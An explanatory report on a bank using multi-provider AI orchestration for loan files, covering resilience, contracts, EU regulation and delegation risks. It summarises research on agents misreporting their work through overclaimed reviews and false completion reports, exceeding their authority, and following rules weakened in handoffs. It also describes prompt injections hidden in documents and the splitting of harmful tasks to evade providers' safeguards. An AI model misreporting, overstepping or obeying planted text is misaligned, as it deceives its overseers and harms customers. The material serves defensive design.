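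A contractor with its own orchestrator can remove Claude from the pool for Pentagon work and use the trace to prove it. One that uses Fugu can't prove this, because Sakana AI deliberately doesn't disclose which models handled a request. Customers can exclude models from plain Fugu, but the pools of Fugu Ultra and Fugu Max are fixed unless a large customer negotiates its own arrangement. The June version of Fugu Ultra was unsuitable for this work because its pool included Claude Opus 4.8.

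### Does orchestration remove export-control risk?

When Sakana AI launched Fugu later in June, it promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". It argued that Fugu's workers are swappable, so if one provider restricts access, Fugu sends the work elsewhere.

This is partly right. The order named two models, and all three of Fugu's named workers stayed available. Fugu could also drop a worker quickly, because its selection head scores each one separately and the software can ignore a score. In the earlier example with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, losing the first worker would leave the other two with 73% and 27% of such requests. The open-weight models in Fugu Max, which include Nvidia's Nemotron family according to Sakana AI, have also made the workers more varied since June.

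Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were never in Fugu's pool, so the suspension didn't test whether Fugu can replace a worker it depends on. The three workers named in June all came from US companies, and that month the US government restricted new models from two of them. An order against foreign use of all advanced American models would have disabled all three workers at once, which is a common-cause failure. Sakana AI is a Japanese company, so such an order would apply to it as well as to its customers.

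Replacing a lost worker also takes time. Sakana AI expects to spend about two weeks training and evaluating an updated Fugu when a new model comes out, which is most of the time the June suspension lasted. The company keeps Fugu Ultra's pool fixed because the system's performance depends on the full pool, so losing a major worker would presumably make its answers worse. Sakana AI's contract also excludes liability for damage caused by government orders, so it doesn't guarantee the promise.

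Orchestration therefore limits the damage from an order against one model or one company, if the others can do the job. It gives much less protection against an order that covers several US providers. Fugu was less available to the European bank than Fable 5, which came back after less than three weeks. Fugu was still closed to the European Union in early December, and its terms also exclude the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

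### What a replacement costs

The work depends mainly on whether the replacement comes from the same provider.

| What changes | Another model from the same provider | A model from a new provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Usually small corrections | Often substantial rewriting |
| Tool and message formats | Mostly the same | Different, unless a gateway translates them |
| Cached context | Lost | Lost |
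| Tests | All the old files | All the old files, plus refusals and error codes |
| Price | New rates | New rates, and the same text may count as more tokens |
| Approval | Review of the new model | Also a new contract, security review and data-protection review |

Cached context is text that the provider has already processed and stored, such as the bank's lending policy, so that later requests can reuse it cheaply. A different model can't use the stored version, so the text has to be processed and stored again. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens, and charges 90% less than that for reading cached text and 25% more for storing it. For a 15,000-token lending policy, reading from the cache costs 0.75 cents and storing it again costs 9.4 cents, a difference too small for the bank to notice. But an operator with 1,000 coding agents in the middle of long tasks, each with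 200,000 tokens of history, would pay $1,250 to load those histories into a new model, compared with $100 to read them from the old model's cache.

Token prices hardly matter to the bank. A loan file that costs 24 cents with Fable 5.2 would cost 16 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol, so switching would save $400 a year on 5,000 files. If engineers need five days to adapt the instructions and software, and a credit specialist needs three days to read test drafts, the switch would cost $4,800 at $600 a day. The bank would need 12 years to recover that, so it has little reason to switch for a lower price, but it still needs to be ready in case it is forced to switch.

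Approving a replacement model may take longer than the engineering. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their internal policies, promises to customers, data rules, validation procedures and industry regulations before they reroute work to another model. It also advises them to record when access stopped and which substitute they used. If the bank's reviews take four weeks, a replacement chosen on 12 June goes live after Fable 5 is back. The bank should approve at least one spare model for each step in advance, and keep those approvals current as the models change.

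Prepaid money can also be hard to move. Credits for Sakana AI's service expire after six months, and the company generally doesn't refund them.

### Terms that add up

With several providers, the bank has to obey several contracts, and a loan file that passes through all the workers has to meet the strictest rule on each point. This table compares Anthropic's commercial terms with Sakana AI's standard terms.

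| Subject | Claude, bought from Anthropic | Fugu, standard terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the customer's data | Anthropic may not do it | Sakana AI may, unless the customer opts out |
| Personal information | A data-processing agreement covers it | The customer must not enter it |
| Using answers to train models | Not for competing models | Not for any new model |
| Building a competing product | Forbidden | Forbidden |
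| Notice for ending the contract without cause | 30 days | 15 days |
| Usual cap on damages | Fees for the last 12 months | Fees for the last six months |

The rule on personal information would prevent the use of Fugu for loan files even if Sakana AI sold it in the EU. The bakery's application contains the owner's name and bank statements, and Sakana AI specifically tells customers in its terms not to submit sensitive financial information. In October, Sakana AI's *Sakana API Platform、エンタープライズ向けにアーリーアクセスプログラムを開始* (2026) announced early access to a business service more suitable for large customers, with audit logs, a data-processing agreement and a commitment not to train on customers' inputs.

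A single model can also carry stricter terms than the rest of a provider's range. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. If the bank had promised its borrowers that no supplier would store their files, its compliance department would have to reject Fable 5, even if it had already approved another Claude model. Anthropic can also change its general terms with 30 days' notice, so a worker that meets the bank's rules now may later stop meeting them.

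The bans on training models limit how the bank can prepare for losing a provider. An obvious backup is a small in-house model trained on several thousand of Claude's assessments to write similar ones. The bank's lawyers would have to decide whether a private drafting tool counts as a "competing" model, but Sakana AI's wider ban would clearly cover it. Assessments that loan officers wrote before the bank used AI are safer training material.

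### What EU financial rules require

The bank also has legal duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. DORA covers contracts for technology services, including rented AI models. Its strictest rules concern services that support a "critical or important" function, which broadly means one whose failure would materially harm the firm's finances, its services or its ability to meet its legal obligations. Business lending probably qualifies. A backlog of 720 working hours after 12 days suggests that staff cannot easily take over the drafting, so the bank seems to have a weak case for calling the AI only a convenience.

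Before signing a contract for such a service, the bank has to assess concentration risk, which includes how hard the provider would be to replace and how much the bank already depends on it or on closely connected companies. It must also consider long chains of subcontractors. DORA doesn't set a minimum number of providers, and adding providers doesn't necessarily help. The bank's workflow uses three providers, but it stops if any one of them withdraws. All three may be American, and two may run in the same cloud.

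The bank also needs a written exit plan, which it must test and review. The plan must allow it to move the work to another provider or bring it in-house without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of its service to customers. The contract must provide for a transition period in which the old provider keeps serving the bank. Anthropic's standard terms end access when the contract ends, so the bank would have to negotiate this period.

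No clause can oblige a provider to keep serving the bank in defiance of its own government. A good exit plan therefore has to cover a withdrawal without notice as well as an orderly move. British bank regulators make the same distinction and call the sudden kind a stressed exit. For the drafting step, the plan could look like this:

1. If one model disappears, the bank switches to another model from the same provider, which it has already tested and approved.
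2. If the whole provider disappears, it switches to a second provider, whose contract, credentials and instructions are ready.
3. If all its US providers disappear, it runs an open-weight model in Europe, and loan officers write the more difficult assessments themselves.

Once a year, the bank could turn off its usual drafting model for a day and process that day's 20 files with each replacement. This would reveal an expired contract or a broken instruction much more reliably than reviewing the document would.

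DORA also allows EU authorities to supervise critical technology suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervision may make a supplier more resilient, but EU authorities can't overrule a US export order, and the bank remains responsible for its own exit plan.

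### Open-weight models as a reserve

A provider can't switch off a model whose weights are on the bank's own computers. It can stop publishing new versions, but the old one keeps working and doesn't change unless the bank changes it. This makes an open-weight model the only reserve that would still work if the bank lost every closed provider at once.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, but for many steps of a loan file, that gap matters far less than having no model. Copying figures from a scan into fixed fields takes less ability than spotting an unusual risk in a business plan, so the reserve model will probably do better at extraction than at reviewing. Published results are only a rough guide. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, but Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit too, so the material was a poor test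 of top ability. Sakana AI reports that Fugu Max, which relies heavily on open-weight models, performs close to elite models at a half to a sixth of the cost. But Sakana sells Fugu Max, and the product is a managed pool of models, which the bank couldn't copy by downloading one. Testing the reserve model on the bank's 200 old loan files would be more informative.

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers. If the bank runs such a model on its own hardware, no loan data goes to China, but its compliance department or a government customer may still object to the model's origin. OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral also publish weights.

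Hardware for a replacement model can cost far more than the worker it replaces. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At $3 an hour, renting one all year would cost about $26,000, compared with $1,200 a year for drafting with Fable 5.2. Renting it for ten hours a day during a 12-day suspension would cost only $360, but many other companies would be looking for the same hardware if several large providers withdrew at once. An American cloud company might also have to obey the same order. A cheaper arrangement than year-round rental is to store the weights, contract with a European host for capacity on short notice, and run the 200 test files there every few months. Newer open-weight models will outperform the stored one, so the bank should test them on the same files and replace its reserve when one does clearly better.

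## What can go wrong when work is delegated to a model that cannot be inspected?

A tested reserve keeps a worker available, but the bank still has to hand its loan files to models whose work it can't watch. The risk grows with what a worker can do. Suppose the bank lets the drafting model open the bakery's files itself, order a report from the credit agency and prepare the letter with the loan offer. Delegating this work takes four steps:

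1. The orchestrator states the task and its limits, for example that no offer goes out before the loan officer agrees.
2. It grants permissions, such as access to the bakery's folder and to the bank's account with the credit agency.
3. The worker does the job and returns a report.
4. The orchestrator accepts the result or rejects it.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. They say that before handing over a task, the orchestrator should consider its verifiability (how difficult and costly it is to check the result) and its reversibility (whether the effects can be undone). The extracted figures are easy to check and correct. The credit assessment is hard to check because the bank learns only years later whether the bakery repays. The offer letter is easy to check, but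 the bank can't take it back once the bakery has it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that the orchestrator keep dividing a task until it can check every piece.

Their paper is a proposal without experiments. A related proposal, *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026), tests written contracts between orchestrators and workers, but mostly in simulation. Its software records a limit on how far workers may pass a task on but does not enforce it, and a worker can misreport how many tokens it used.

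There is more evidence about the failures than about the proposed designs. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems into 14 types. Breakdowns between agents, such as going ahead without asking for a missing detail, made up 32.3% of the failures. In 11.8%, an agent ignored the task's stated requirements, and in 9.1%, a wrong result passed a check. These runs used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the proportions may have changed, but experiments with newer models still find failures at every step.

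### Constraints that weaken between workers

A worker that never sees the original instructions depends on what the orchestrator or an earlier worker passes on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a rule when it is passed between models. In each run, a reviewing model correctly identified something blocking an action, such as the lack of approval to share a document outside the company. The next stage turned this finding into a handoff note. Another model, which saw the note but not the full rules, then chose what to do.

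| How the note presented the rule | Rule lost its force | Forbidden action chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied directly | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary handoff | 100% | 54.2% |
| Summary compressed over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left for someone else to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |

A weakened note could still mention the missing approval, but as a formality or a point to keep in mind. Sun and colleagues restored the whole rule to 64 damaged notes: the instruction to stop, what was missing, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero in 128 runs. In a separate comparison, adding only the instruction to stop also reduced them to zero, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4%. For the bank, "the credit report has not arrived" is therefore a much weaker instruction than "do not send the offer until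 the credit report is in the file".

The tasks were artificial, and the researchers had instructed the last model not to let a caveat alone stop it. The table shows how much damage a bad note can do, but gives little evidence of how often real orchestrators write one. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found the same failure under less restrictive conditions. In more than 2,500 runs with agents working for different people or organisations, delegated subtasks frequently dropped or changed price ceilings, renewal caps and approval requirements. They give no rate because they designed their tests to identify which failures occur.

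The bank's own code can keep fixed rules from being lost in paraphrase by attaching them, word for word, to every request, which adds a few hundred tokens each time. This doesn't work for rules that concern more than one subtask. For example, a worker that sees only one application can't apply a cap on total lending to one family. Dividing tasks until each piece is easy to check also makes losing a rule more likely, because it adds handoffs. If each handoff preserves a paraphrased rule 95% of the time, four handoffs preserve it only 81% of the time.

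### What a provider's safeguards can't see

Dividing a task among providers also weakens their safeguards, because each provider's classifiers check only the requests that provider receives. If someone splits a harmful project among three providers, each may receive what looks like an ordinary technical question, and none receives the purpose or the combined result. Tomašev and colleagues point out that harmful intent often becomes visible only when someone puts the pieces together. Research by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, cited in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), shows that people can combine individually safe models to do harm that neither model could reliably do alone. Anthropic's newer practice of looking for patterns across many requests doesn't solve this, since it can't include requests sent to OpenAI or Google.

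An operator can cause the problem without meaning to. If the bank opens its orchestrator to customers as a chat service, the orchestrator may split up a harmful request just as it would any other long request. The bank should screen the whole request before dividing it, and the combined answer before sending it. Its own filter will probably be weaker than a provider's, and screening won't stop an operator who wants to cause harm.

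Missing context can also raise the chance of a false alarm over a drug company's application. The bank can state the purpose in every request, but a provider has little reason to trust a statement that anyone could write.

### Permissions wider than the subtask needs

Workers often get the same permissions as the orchestrator. In the sample instructions in *MS-Eval* (2026), a delegation benchmark, workers inherit the tools and file access of the model that calls them unless a configuration file overrides this. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) examines three popular agent toolkits (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It concludes that methods for limiting delegated authority are mature, but that nobody has combined them into a product for workers the operator doesn't trust.

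If the drafting model inherits access to every customer's folder, a single mistake can expose all of them. Checking the finished work may not reveal the exposure. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of agents that exceed their instructions, gives the example of an agent that published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix. Someone who checked only the fix would have accepted the work.

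Tomašev and colleagues propose permission tokens that each worker can restrict further but not widen. For the bakery's application, a token that expires after an hour could allow the drafting model to read one folder and order one credit report. The bank's software has to enforce these limits, because a model can ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

Tighter permissions also stop some legitimate work. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) presents a system that checks each request against the agent's granted authority and its earlier actions in the session. On 949 test cases that paired a task with an attack, the system lowered the agents' usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The checks nearly always took less than a quarter of a millisecond.

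A worker model can leak data even when its permissions are perfectly enforced. *DelegateGuard* (2026) shows that narrowing permissions at each step can stop a worker from sending data to an unauthorised address or increasing its own authority. But it proves that permissions which ignore the content and quantity of messages can't prevent a leak through a channel that the worker is allowed to use and outsiders can observe. For instance, the drafting model is allowed to write to the credit agency, so it could include the owner's bank statements in the order. To prevent this, the bank also has to control the content, by replacing the free-text message with a form that holds only the company's name and registration number.

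### Hostile text that travels with the file

A dishonest applicant could hide a sentence in a business plan, in white text on a white page, stating that the bank has already verified the accounts and that reviewers should raise no objections. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that a model reads. The extraction model receives the sentence as part of an outside document. If it copies the sentence into a "remarks" field, the drafting model receives it from the bank's own orchestrator, next to the lending policy, where it looks more trustworthy. The draft may then carry it to the reviewing model. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of agentic viruses, prompts that make a model pass copies of them to the next model.

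*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an orchestrator follows a compromised worker when another worker contradicts it. In each of the 1,890 tasks, one of four workers had a risky goal and the other three served the user. The hazards included web pages with planted instructions and add-on tools with harmful code. When another worker contradicted the risky response, the orchestrators still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average. The researchers recorded this failure in only 760 of 27,826 valid runs, so the 72.0% figure comes from a small part of the data. When orchestrators consulted all four workers, a safer response was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%.

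Workers' names influenced which ones the orchestrators relied on. When the researchers swapped the labels showing which workers belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky response nearly three times as often. In another example, they labelled a cheaper model as a top one. That worker fetched a web page containing a planted instruction and deleted a file, and the final answer was an ordinary summary of good programming practice.

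Hiding the workers' names from the orchestrator worked most consistently of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried. Checking before acting helped only when the surrounding software passed on enough evidence. The bank can also design its workflow to limit the damage. A model that reads outside documents should not be able to send or change anything, and a field that accepts only numbers cannot contain an instruction. However, a business plan is mostly prose, and the drafting model has to read some of it. The orchestrator can mark the text as quoted, but a model may still follow an instruction in it.

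### Reports that claim too much

A worker's report can be wrong even when nobody has interfered with it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review collections of files, such as a company's billing software or a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection fitted within every model's input limit, so the models could have read all the files. The researchers counted a file as read if the model had received even one line found only in that file.

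By this generous standard, agents running on five of the closed models left files unread in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the report either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. About 55% of all reviews were therefore misleading.

| Model | Reviews that covered every file | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
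| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 85% |

Gemini refused three of the five kinds of review, so its row covers only 40 reviews, while the others cover 100 each. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

The agents covered more files when they were required to use helpers, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete remained misleading. A helper's false claim can also reach the user. Smyth and colleagues quote the system card for Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on other agents' claims to users without verifying them.

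Other studies find that failed work often comes with a confident report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents that explicitly signalled completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the inaccurate claims in coding agents' reports overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but it had sent the code to the wrong copy of the project, so the user never got the requested change.

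The bank should therefore check what happened instead of relying on the report. If its own software serves the files, it can see whether the drafting model opened all three years of accounts. This catches unread files but not careless reading. If the provider's software opens the files, the bank has only the provider's record. Asking another model to judge the report is a poor substitute, because *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that AI judges treat confident closing language as evidence of success. The bank can reduce this effect by giving the judge the files and the result without the drafting model's closing message.

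### What a summary of the reasoning leaves out

An orchestrator often receives only a worker's result. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for running personal AI agents, presents this as an advantage because the orchestrator doesn't have to read everything its workers wrote. If the worker is a closed model, the orchestrator gets at most a summary of the worker's reasoning.

Suppose the bakery's accounts lack one month's revenue, and the drafting model assumes it was the same as the month before. The full reasoning would contain this assumption, but the bank receives only a summary and can't check the rest for warning signs. The summary might mention only that the model checked revenue and debt over three years, which is true but omits what matters most to the loan officer. It can also leave out doubts, abandoned approaches, or a remark that a sentence in the business plan settled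 the question.

The full reasoning would help, but it might not show what drove the answer either. Tomašev and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the reasoning a model writes on the way to an answer doesn't always match its internal state. For instance, if most of the sample assessments in the bank's prompt recommend approval, the model may lean towards approval for that reason but write a plausible paragraph about cash flow.

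The bank can test for some of these influences without access to the model's reasoning. It could send the bakery's file 20 times with the usual samples and 20 times with a balanced set. If the model recommends approval 16 times with the usual samples and 9 times with the balanced set, the samples probably affect its judgment. This method finds only influences that someone thought to test. The bank can also require every draft to list missing data and assumptions. That would expose the missing month if the model lists it, but Smyth and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would.

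### When no worker is responsible for the whole

The orchestrator can still reject a bad result, but agents seldom check each other's work properly unless required to. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that checks happened only when the software enforced them. No agent in the runs they studied went back to a source on its own initiative to test another agent's factual claim. In one run, the lead agent reported that four outlets agreed without opening any of them.

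A superficial check isn't enough. Cemri and colleagues describe a system that wrote a chess program and checked that the code compiled, but not that the program followed the rules of chess. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied their failure categories to newer models and found that mistaken checks separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other category. With Gemini 3 Flash, mistaken checks occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of this gap is expected, since a check has more opportunity to go wrong when the result is wrong.

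Srinivasan and colleagues investigated why a team can behave less safely than one agent running the same model. In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the result showed which goal the agents favoured. A single agent wrote the whole program, while in each team a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

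With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The test group contained 28 patients with sepsis, so the teams' programs missed 16 or 17 more of them on average. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two less capable models. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

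The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and leaves wider problems to the others. Another model read the records of every run and noted whether any agent had tested the whole program, whether any had discovered harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so they explain 84% of it. Adjusting for testing and discovery alone reduced it only to 16.8 points, so the largest part seems to come from agents that noticed the harm and didn't try to fix it.

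The 84% applies to one task. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The model that labelled the sepsis runs also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program and to give one agent the authority to change any part of it to meet them. This brought the teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, and to within a few points of it on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained eight points behind. Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

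Every team in this experiment ran a single Anthropic model, so the results don't show how a team of models from several providers would behave. They still suggest that the bank should give one worker the whole file, the lending policy and the power to stop the process. That uses more tokens, and this worker may make the same mistakes as the others.

Teams can also do badly when each agent serves a different person. In four simulated settings, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent that served everyone. When researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the single agent achieved 64%. Adding a team lead helped. In a fully booked clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.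 The bank could have the same problem if every loan officer had an agent and all the agents shared one daily request limit.

### Approval before irreversible acts

The usual safeguard for irreversible actions is to have a person approve them first. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking. If the drafting model takes 15 actions on each of 20 files a day, a loan officer who confirms every action must make 300 decisions, which takes five hours at a minute each. If she confirms only the credit enquiry and the offer letter, she makes 40 and can spend several minutes on each letter.

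The loan officer also needs to see the original evidence. In Sun and colleagues' tests, instructing the last model to request human approval reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero, but 95.3% of the notes still failed to present the rule as binding. If she reads only such a note, she may also conclude that the missing credit report is a formality. The approval screen should therefore show her the bank's own rule and whether the report is in the file, both taken directly from the bank's records.

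An objection also has to stop the process. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a security agent marked a malicious software package as blocked, and the release agent shipped the code anyway. The bank can prevent a similar failure by denying the drafting model access to the function that sends letters and having its own software send each letter only after the loan officer approves that exact text.

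## Who is answerable for what a worker produced?

A loan officer who approves the exact text of every letter can still approve a wrong decision. Suppose the bakery's owner runs it in her own name rather than through a company. Her accounts show a profit of €84,000, but the extraction model misreads the 8 as a 3 and returns €34,000. Repaying €200,000 over ten years would cost her about €25,500 a year, and the lending policy requires a profit of at least 1.5 times that, or about €38,000. The drafting model therefore recommends refusing the loan. The reviewing model doesn't get the scanned pages, so it doesn't catch the error, and the loan officer signs the letter. The owner borrows from another lender at an interest rate two percentage points higher, which costs her about €4,000 extra in the first year.

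Suppose also that the bank bought its orchestrator from a vendor. Each party can then find out a different part of what happened.

| Party | What it can find out | What it may owe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | That the bank refused her, and which figures it used if she asks for her data | Nothing |
| Bank | The scan, the wrong figure and, if it holds the trace, which worker returned it | A corrected decision, and possibly compensation |
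| Orchestration vendor | Its own instructions and choice of workers, and the trace if it runs the orchestrator | Whatever it promised the bank |
| Provider of the extraction model | Which version and serving software handled the request, if it still has the records | Very little under standard terms |
| Provider of the reviewing model | The same for its own request, which didn't include the scan | Very little under standard terms |

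The providers don't learn that the bank refused a loan unless someone tells them.

### Accuracy and damages in the providers' contracts

Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer must judge whether an answer suits its purpose and whether a person should review it before use. The customer must also warn its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. Anthropic gives no warranty that answers are accurate or complete. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement likewise makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy. OpenAI does warrant that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but that warranty is little help when a model misreads a digit.

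Like Anthropic, OpenAI caps most damages at the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Its agreement may have changed since May 2025, but ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, still lists the 12-month cap in 2026. If the bank pays the extraction provider about as much as it pays for drafting, $1,200 a year, the cap would prevent the bank from recovering even the owner's first year of extra interest.

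The contracts also contain indemnities, in which one party promises to defend the other against outside claims and pay any damages. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their customers indemnities for intellectual property claims, such as a newspaper's complaint that an answer copies its article. Neither company's indemnity covers a complaint about a wrongly refused loan.

Orchestration weakens even the providers' protection against copyright claims. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining its answers with technology or content from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude any output that the customer modified or used in combination with other companies' products. The bank's final assessment might contain sentences from three providers' models. If the trace showed that a copied sentence came entirely from Claude, Anthropic might still have to help. OpenAI could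 refuse to help with a sentence from its own model simply because the bank had combined the answer with other companies' products.

Customers give indemnities too. Anthropic's customers must defend it against outside claims related to the data they submit, and OpenAI's must do the same for claims related to the applications they build. If the bakery's owner sued a provider instead of the bank, the bank might therefore have to pay for the provider's defence and any damages. The caps don't apply to these indemnities, so the bank could owe a provider far more than the provider could owe the bank. (Anthropic makes an exception to the extent that the claim arises from its own misconduct or violation of the law.)

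OpenAI allocates responsibility the same way in its terms for finished products. Users of its agent features are responsible for what the agents do, and users of ChatGPT for Financial Services remain responsible for their decisions. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small vendor probably can't.

### When a vendor promises more than its providers

A vendor can protect itself by passing the providers' disclaimers on to its own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* shows a clause from three software contracts that repeats Anthropic's warning about factual statements almost word for word and binds the customer to Anthropic's terms. Such a clause leaves the bank with no promise of accuracy from anyone.

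Other vendors may promise more to win customers. Suppose a vendor guarantees 50 banks that 99% of extracted figures will be correct, and accepts damages of up to €500,000 per bank. A single change to the extraction model could break the guarantee at all 50 banks and leave the vendor owing up to €25 million. If the vendor paid the model's provider €300,000 over the previous year, it could recover at most that amount, or 1.2% of its losses. It would also have to show that the provider broke the contract, although the provider never promised accuracy.

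The vendor has to cover the other €24.7 million from its own money or insurance. If it goes bankrupt, the guarantee is worth little to the banks. A bank should therefore ask for proof of insurance that covers errors by rented models, and check whether the policy limits the total payout for one event that affects many customers. A vendor can more safely promise things it controls, such as running an arithmetic check on every file, linking each figure to its place in the scan, and correcting a reported error within a day.

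The bank can create the same gap itself. If it advertises that an expert examines every application in full, but the loan officer reads only the draft, the bank has promised applicants a fuller review than they get.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, these include systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, except those that detect financial fraud. The bakery's owner counts as a natural person because she trades in her own name. A limited company doesn't, but a bank that uses one system for both kinds of applicant still has to meet the high-risk rules. The system is probably still high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a human decision, but not if they profile people, which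 includes automatically evaluating a person's finances.

Under the Act, the "provider" of a system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. This is often not the company that rents out the model, so "system provider" is a clearer name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an official copy of the amended text, sets out when a customer becomes a system provider. The bank's role depends on how it got the system.

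| How the bank got the system | System provider | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its engineers built it from rented models | The bank | The bank |
| It bought a product made for credit assessment | The vendor | The bank |
| It bought a general-purpose orchestrator and used it for credit | The bank | The bank |

The bank would also become a system provider if it put its own name on the vendor's credit product or substantially modified it.

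A system provider must manage risks, test accuracy, document the system, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. It must also assess whether the system meets the requirements before putting it into use. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system. It must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to overrule the system. Before using the system for credit assessment, it must also examine how this could affect people's fundamental rights.

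In the bakery's case, the loan officer has the authority to overrule the draft but lacks the scan, so she cannot notice the misread 8. The bank would struggle to defend this as effective oversight. Six months of logs may also be too little, because an applicant might not discover the error for a year, and legal deadlines for claims often run for several years.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models to give documentation to those who build systems on them, covering the models' capabilities and limitations among other things. The bank might learn from this documentation that a model reads poor scans badly, but it won't learn why the model misread this particular scan.

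Article 25 also requires the provider of a particular system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply. The amended text lists AI models among the things supplied. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement to extend the duties to providers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable.

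If the bank turns a general-purpose system into a credit system, the original maker must share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. This duty does not apply if the maker has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the maker's terms can be enough, so the bank should check for one before it starts building.

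The high-risk rules are not yet in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments moved their start for uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lawmakers cite delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. Banks welcomed the delay, Clancy reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026), but from August they still had to tell customers when they were using a chatbot.

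Systems already in use on the new date also get a grace period. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments clarify this period. Broadly, an existing system comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing a worker counts as such a change, so a bank that changes workers twice a year shouldn't rely on the exemption.

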